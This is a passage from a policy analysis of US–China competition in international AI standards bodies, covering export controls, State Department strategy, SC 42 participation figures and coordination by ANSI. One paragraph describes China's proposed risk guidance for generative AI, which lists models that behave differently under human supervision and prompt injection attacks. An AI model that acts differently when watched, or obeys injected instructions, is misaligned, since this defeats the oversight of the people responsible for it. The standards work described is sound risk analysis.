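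Supporters of a firmer line think the United States has been too passive. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *The United States Needs a National Standards Strategy* that keeping American leadership now requires "active, strategic engagement". Agarwal's *The Silent Struggle*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technology competition, similarly calls for action against China's growing influence. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to help shape multilateral AI frameworks instead of avoiding them. Industry could accept much of this, since ITI and the Chamber have both asked for more American participation.

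The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". The plan also calls for using the US position in standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence", in a passage quoted by ANSI (2025). These ideas imply different priorities, because if the largest ecosystem sets the standards, selling American AI abroad matters more than winning arguments in committees.

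The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released that December, lists five "core, vital national interests" abroad. One is that American technology and "U.S. standards" should lead the world, above all in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. ANSI (2025) quoted the sentence in its news report without objecting. But ANSI has asked for international standards that Americans help to write, which is not what the phrase "U.S. standards" suggests.

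In January 2026, the U.S. Department of State's *Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2026-2030* (2026) proposed that partners using American technology should prefer the standards Washington favours. To enforce this, the department would "make licenses contingent on support at fora like the International Telecommunications Union". It also intends to set up new bodies where it considers international coordination weak. In his foreword, reprinted in *The Institutional Architecture of America First* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that past policy had put the "rules-based order" above American interests, whereas industry's case assumes that the rules serve those interests.

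The argument for the licence condition is plausible. Many governments want American chips and AI systems, and if China already uses economic pressure to win votes, the United States gives up an advantage by refusing to use its own. The pressure would work most directly at the ITU, where the government that wants the technology also casts the vote. In ISO, the vote belongs to a national standards body, which may be private, as ANSI is.

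Andrew Updegrove, a standards lawyer who has helped review ANSI's strategy since 2005, criticised the plan in *New Department of State Strategic Plan Calls for Radical Change* (2026). He worried that it would bring coercion into a system built on consensus, but he did not object to firm diplomacy in general. He noted that countries have long formed coalitions in ISO, IEC and the ITU, and that the Biden administration had also planned to get more Americans elected to technical bodies.

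He also doubted the plan would work. The government does not generally own and license technology, and it can't decide who receives patent licences under a standards body's rules. It can refuse export licences, but the Commerce Department has traditionally handled those, and Updegrove thought tying them to particular standards might be unworkable. The government also can't force companies to join new standards bodies or make the world market adopt their standards.

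An export licence allows an American company to make a sale, so refusing one to punish a foreign government would also punish the company. Updegrove did not raise this further difficulty.

Updegrove warned more broadly that China or Europe could copy the American approach. He conceded that both had already taken milder steps in that direction, which makes it harder to argue that American restraint is holding them back. The argument still holds in a narrower form, because Washington would struggle to repeat its 2023 complaint about Chinese economic pressure, or to rally other countries behind it, while making its own licences depend on their votes.

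Updegrove hoped the plan's harsher language was only for show, and some later proposals have been milder. An April bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have a US ambassador consult companies and then promote ITU candidates who support American economic and security aims. In August, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) called for work with like-minded partners on standards and for "robust and deliberate American participation" in international bodies. Its passage on standards does not mention licences. But the State Department's plan runs until September 2030, and governments that buy American technology can't assume the department has dropped the condition.

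## What happened when governments intervened and Chinese participation grew

The State Department plans to use export licences to influence standards work. The Commerce Department had already disrupted that work with export controls, apparently without intending to. In May 2019 it added Huawei to the Entity List, and American engineers on committees with Huawei staff no longer knew what they could legally tell them.

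### Huawei and the export rules

An engineer who thinks a draft standard is unworkable may have to explain how her company's product handles the problem. Under US export rules, that explanation can count as a release of technology, which requires a licence if the listener works for a company on the Entity List. Huawei stayed in the standards committees after it was added to the list, so American companies had to take legal advice, say less or stay away.

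In June 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a first remedy that let companies release certain technology to Huawei without a licence if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard. The rule also covered 114 of Huawei's foreign affiliates, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Allows U.S. Companies to Work with Huawei on Standards* (2020). It applied only to lightly controlled technology, meaning items that the department's control list doesn't name or restricts only for anti-terrorism reasons, and the work had to take place in a voluntary consensus body.

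The department thought this restored the situation that existed before the listing, but companies still had doubts. In January 2022 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the rule covered no listed company except Huawei, and that nobody was sure which organisations counted as standards bodies. It wanted the exemption to depend on the activity instead of the organisation.

A second rule, in September 2022, largely did this. It covered software as well as technology, and NIST announced that it addressed releases to parties on the Entity List generally. The law firm Gesmer wrote that the rule gave commenters "virtually everything" they had asked for, and that most standards bodies could now let any listed company take part fully. The blog post *Department of Commerce Gives Industry What it asked for* noted that the government had not defined "low-level technology", and asked whether a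 standard available only to a consortium's members counts as published.

By then the uncertainty had lasted more than three years. In December 2023 the US-China Business Council wrote that Chinese participation in US-led standards work had continued to fall despite the new rules, and it attributed the rival Chinese standards in home networking to this decline. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) gave a different account that week. It said that some American organisations withdrew from standards work, Huawei took over leadership posts, and Chinese organisations then set standards that kept American products out of global markets.

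Both accounts could be right about different bodies. But neither group gave figures, named a rival standard, or named an organisation that had left. TIA cited one article, by Nigel Cory of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, on energy efficiency standards for servers and data centres. Nobody independent of industry appears to have tested the claim about home networking.

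China wanted its own networking standards long before the United States listed Huawei, and the council itself wrote only that the listing had "accelerated" the trend. *Strategic technology competition revisited* (Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, 2025) describes how China backed its own security protocol for wireless networks, WAPI, in 2003 and planned to require it in every wireless network device sold in the country. China compromised after an international backlash that almost became a WTO dispute, though some government departments still require WAPI.

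There is little sign that Chinese experts withdrew from AI standards work. China's counterpart committee to SC 42 recruited 23 new experts for the international committee in 2024, and Huawei was still reporting on SC 42's work in 2026. This is a weak test of the council's claim, because the claim concerned US-led bodies and there is no count of Chinese experts from before the listing. The best-supported part of industry's complaint is the legal uncertainty, which the Commerce Department acknowledged by changing its rules twice.

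### How much of the AI work China leads

China's market regulator says the country has led 78 AI standards. According to Xinhua, 29 of them cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 15 technical bodies worked on the rest. Xinhua did not report what the regulator meant by "led". In an ISO or IEC committee, it could mean that China proposed the project, supplied its leader or edited the text, none of which gives China control over the final wording.

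Figures for SC 42 alone are much smaller. The Chinese figures come from two 2025 reports by the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC), a project that the European Commission and European standards organisations help to fund. *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* gives the number of experts, and *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* lists the projects. The totals are from ISO/IEC JTC 1.

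| | SC 42 total, September 2025 | China, July or December 2025 | China's approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | More than 800 | 106 | 13% |
| Published documents | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Active projects | 61 | 5 | 8% |

These shares are large for one of 49 participating members but far from dominant. Even if all 11 Chinese-led documents and projects are among the regulator's 78, most of those must come from elsewhere. Some may come from the ITU or the IEEE, where a Chinese working group has developed a series on knowledge graphs.

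A count also gives equal weight to very different documents. The six published documents are two full international standards, two technical specifications and two technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. One of the full standards is the fourth part of a series on data quality. One of the five active projects has the same number as a specification China has already led, so the same work could be counted twice.

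SC 42 does not appear to publish a current count of project leaders by country. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, when SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects in October 2020, four of the posts went to Britain, one to China and none to the United States. SESEC reports that Chinese experts now lead two of the five main working groups, those on data and computational methods. SC 42's November 2024 list names an American as head of the data group, so either the head has changed since then or SESEC is mistaken.

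The committee these Chinese experts work in has grown too. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members and six published standards for SC 42. More than a third of the national bodies now involved are from developing countries, which makes the committee more representative but may also add to critics' worries about lobbying.

The better measure would be how often committees adopt Chinese proposals, but nobody seems to have published that figure for AI. In SC 42, China's share of published documents is roughly in line with its share of experts, which gives little support to the Business Council's doubts about large delegations. However, the data don't include the number of rejected proposals. Zhu and colleagues cite 2023 research that found Chinese proposals had met with more scepticism in international standards bodies. This could mean the safeguards work, or that members now judge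 proposals partly by where they come from.

### One Chinese proposal in SC 42

China leads SC 42's project to write guidance on the risks of generative AI. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) proposed the project in its *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), which is dated 8 April and names An Qing of Alibaba as project leader. SAC argued that SC 42's existing standards on risk and management systems did not cover the particular risks of generative AI or specify who should deal with them. It asked for a technical specification, which is easier to pass than a full standard.

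Much of the outline from June 2024 would be familiar to an American AI company. It covers models that help people obtain knowledge about weapons, models that behave differently under human supervision, and prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions take over a system. It also states that holding any single party accountable for malicious users is unreasonable, because a model's developer cannot manage them alone. That principle would benefit both Alibaba and its American competitors.

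The outline also calls for generated content to "align with mainstream social values", without specifying which society's. China already requires AI products to respect "socialist core values", so its regulators could read their own censorship rules into the phrase. A later passage on fairness, however, calls for content that reflects various preferences in society. In November 2024, the phrase "mainstream social values" was still in the copy of ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* filed with India's standards body. Later drafts circulate mainly among committee members, so outsiders can't easily check whether it is still there.

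Other countries had several chances to object. The vote on starting the project opened on 30 October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*. BSI, the British standards body, invited public comments on the proposal in its own *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*. Work started on 12 February 2025, according to *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* from DIN, the German standards body. The project went to the working group on trustworthiness, which had an Irish head in 2024.

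SAC had hoped to have a committee draft by August 2025, but the ballot on that draft didn't open until 8 May 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 25568* from ISS, Serbia's standards body. ISO still listed the project at that stage in June. More than two years after the proposal, China was leading a draft that other members could still change. SAC aimed to publish in January 2027, which looks optimistic.

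In November 2026 the Chinese regulator described a project, almost certainly this one, as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. It said China had developed the text jointly with several countries, but the rules require several countries to take part in any new SC 42 project.

Chinese experts have been preparing a national standard on the same subject. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international text. They told a meeting in December 2025 that they would borrow the international framework but change the technical content so much that it would not count as an adoption of the international standard. Many other experts there wanted to publish the Chinese version first.

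China may help write an international standard and still require something else at home, which is bad news for American companies that expect open committees to prevent rival standards. But participation produces some common ground. By July 2025 China had adopted SC 42's standards on terminology and AI management systems, and its national standard for assessing AI risk management draws on an ISO/IEC one.

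### How Chinese ministries and companies coordinate

China's counterpart to SC 42, which had 602 company members in July 2025, gets most of its expertise from companies, as the US advisory group does. But a state institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, provides the Chinese committee's secretariat, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology administers its parent committee.

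MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) also call for China to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to SESEC. The market regulator now says China has led 78. China may have far exceeded the goal, but the two agencies probably count differently, and officials with a numerical target have a reason to count generously.

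SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing on 8 April 2026 where more than 30 experts and senior figures met officials from three ministries and agencies. Huawei reported on SC 42, a government research academy covered the ITU, and Alibaba covered agent standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols. American companies also follow several bodies, but the Chinese government can hear about all of them at one meeting and compare them with a national plan.

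At a larger gathering that began in late May, an official from the industry ministry urged experts working on AI agents to align with international standards and to promote Chinese ones globally. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) warns foreign companies that China's voluntary guidance documents increasingly lead to formal standards and may become conditions for selling there. Foreign companies can take part in some of this work, but few do. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in two national standards on large language models published in December 2025.

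Zhu and colleagues call the system state-guided, but argue that companies have gained influence within it in recent years. In April, Chinese experts gave overwhelmingly negative feedback on one draft on programming AI chips, because many major chip producers could not meet its requirements.

The SESEC reports are good evidence that the Chinese state coordinates its side of international AI standards work. They do not describe the vote-buying or threats against other countries that the White House alleged in 2023. ISO and IEC rules allow governments to coordinate their experts, and ITI itself asked Washington to coordinate federal agencies better, but Chinese ministries also coordinate the companies.

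### American companies and ANSI

ANSI still works with China, mostly in multilateral settings. SC 42's parent committee, for which ANSI is secretariat, met in Chengdu in November 2025, and the United States and China are both listed as participating members for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). China's AI committee planned to strengthen its ties with ANSI, European bodies and others in 2026, partly to create opportunities for Chinese products abroad.

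ANSI publishes a newsletter in Chinese for members and others with business in China. In the summer issue, ANSI (2026) reported that the Pacific Area Standards Congress, a regional group of national standards bodies, had approved a five-year plan drafted under ANSI's leadership. The group will hold its 2027 meeting in Wuhan. ANSI also follows Chinese policy for its members. For example, ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that Beijing wants to work through the ITU as well as ISO and IEC.

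ANSI's closer bilateral work in 2026 was with partners of the United States. The newsletter describes an agreement with Singapore on AI and other emerging technologies, and a forum with South Korea that included a session on AI standards. It mentions no equivalent with China. Although ANSI objected in 2024 to government coordination with like-minded states, it evidently sees no conflict between keeping committees open and having closer ties with some of their members.

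American companies' involvement is harder to assess. Speakers from Anthropic, Microsoft and IBM took part in ANSI's summit in Denver in July 2026, but speaking at a conference takes much less work than drafting a standard. Andrew Updegrove wrote in *United States Standards Strategy Update Available for Comment* that technology companies had spent a decade moving resources from standards to open-source software. He thought this had left fewer career standards professionals and fewer technical contributions. At the summit, heads of American standards bodies likewise reported that full-time standards jobs in companies had become less common, though many newcomers had strong technical backgrounds. These people are well placed to notice such a change, but they gave no figures and were not describing AI committees in particular.

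The Business Council has a more reassuring explanation for falling American participation. It says companies leave a standards body when they find more value elsewhere. A company that ships open-source code may well influence the industry more than one that spends three years on a terminology standard. But if regulators or large customers later require the standard, the absent company will have had no say in it. TIA said, for example, that an ITU study group on optical networks had gone several years without a visible US delegation, and that this had hurt American suppliers.

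Some organisations are trying to connect the two kinds of work. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, has a process for writing specifications with the tools software developers already use, and these specifications can then be submitted to JTC 1. NIST is testing "zero drafts", early texts on AI that it prepares with public comments before a formal committee starts work. If the Chamber is right that early contributions matter most, these drafts could give American experts an advantage without restricting Chinese ones. American companies will still face Chinese competition in open source, because Beijing is promoting open-source AI as another way to spread its technology and standards.
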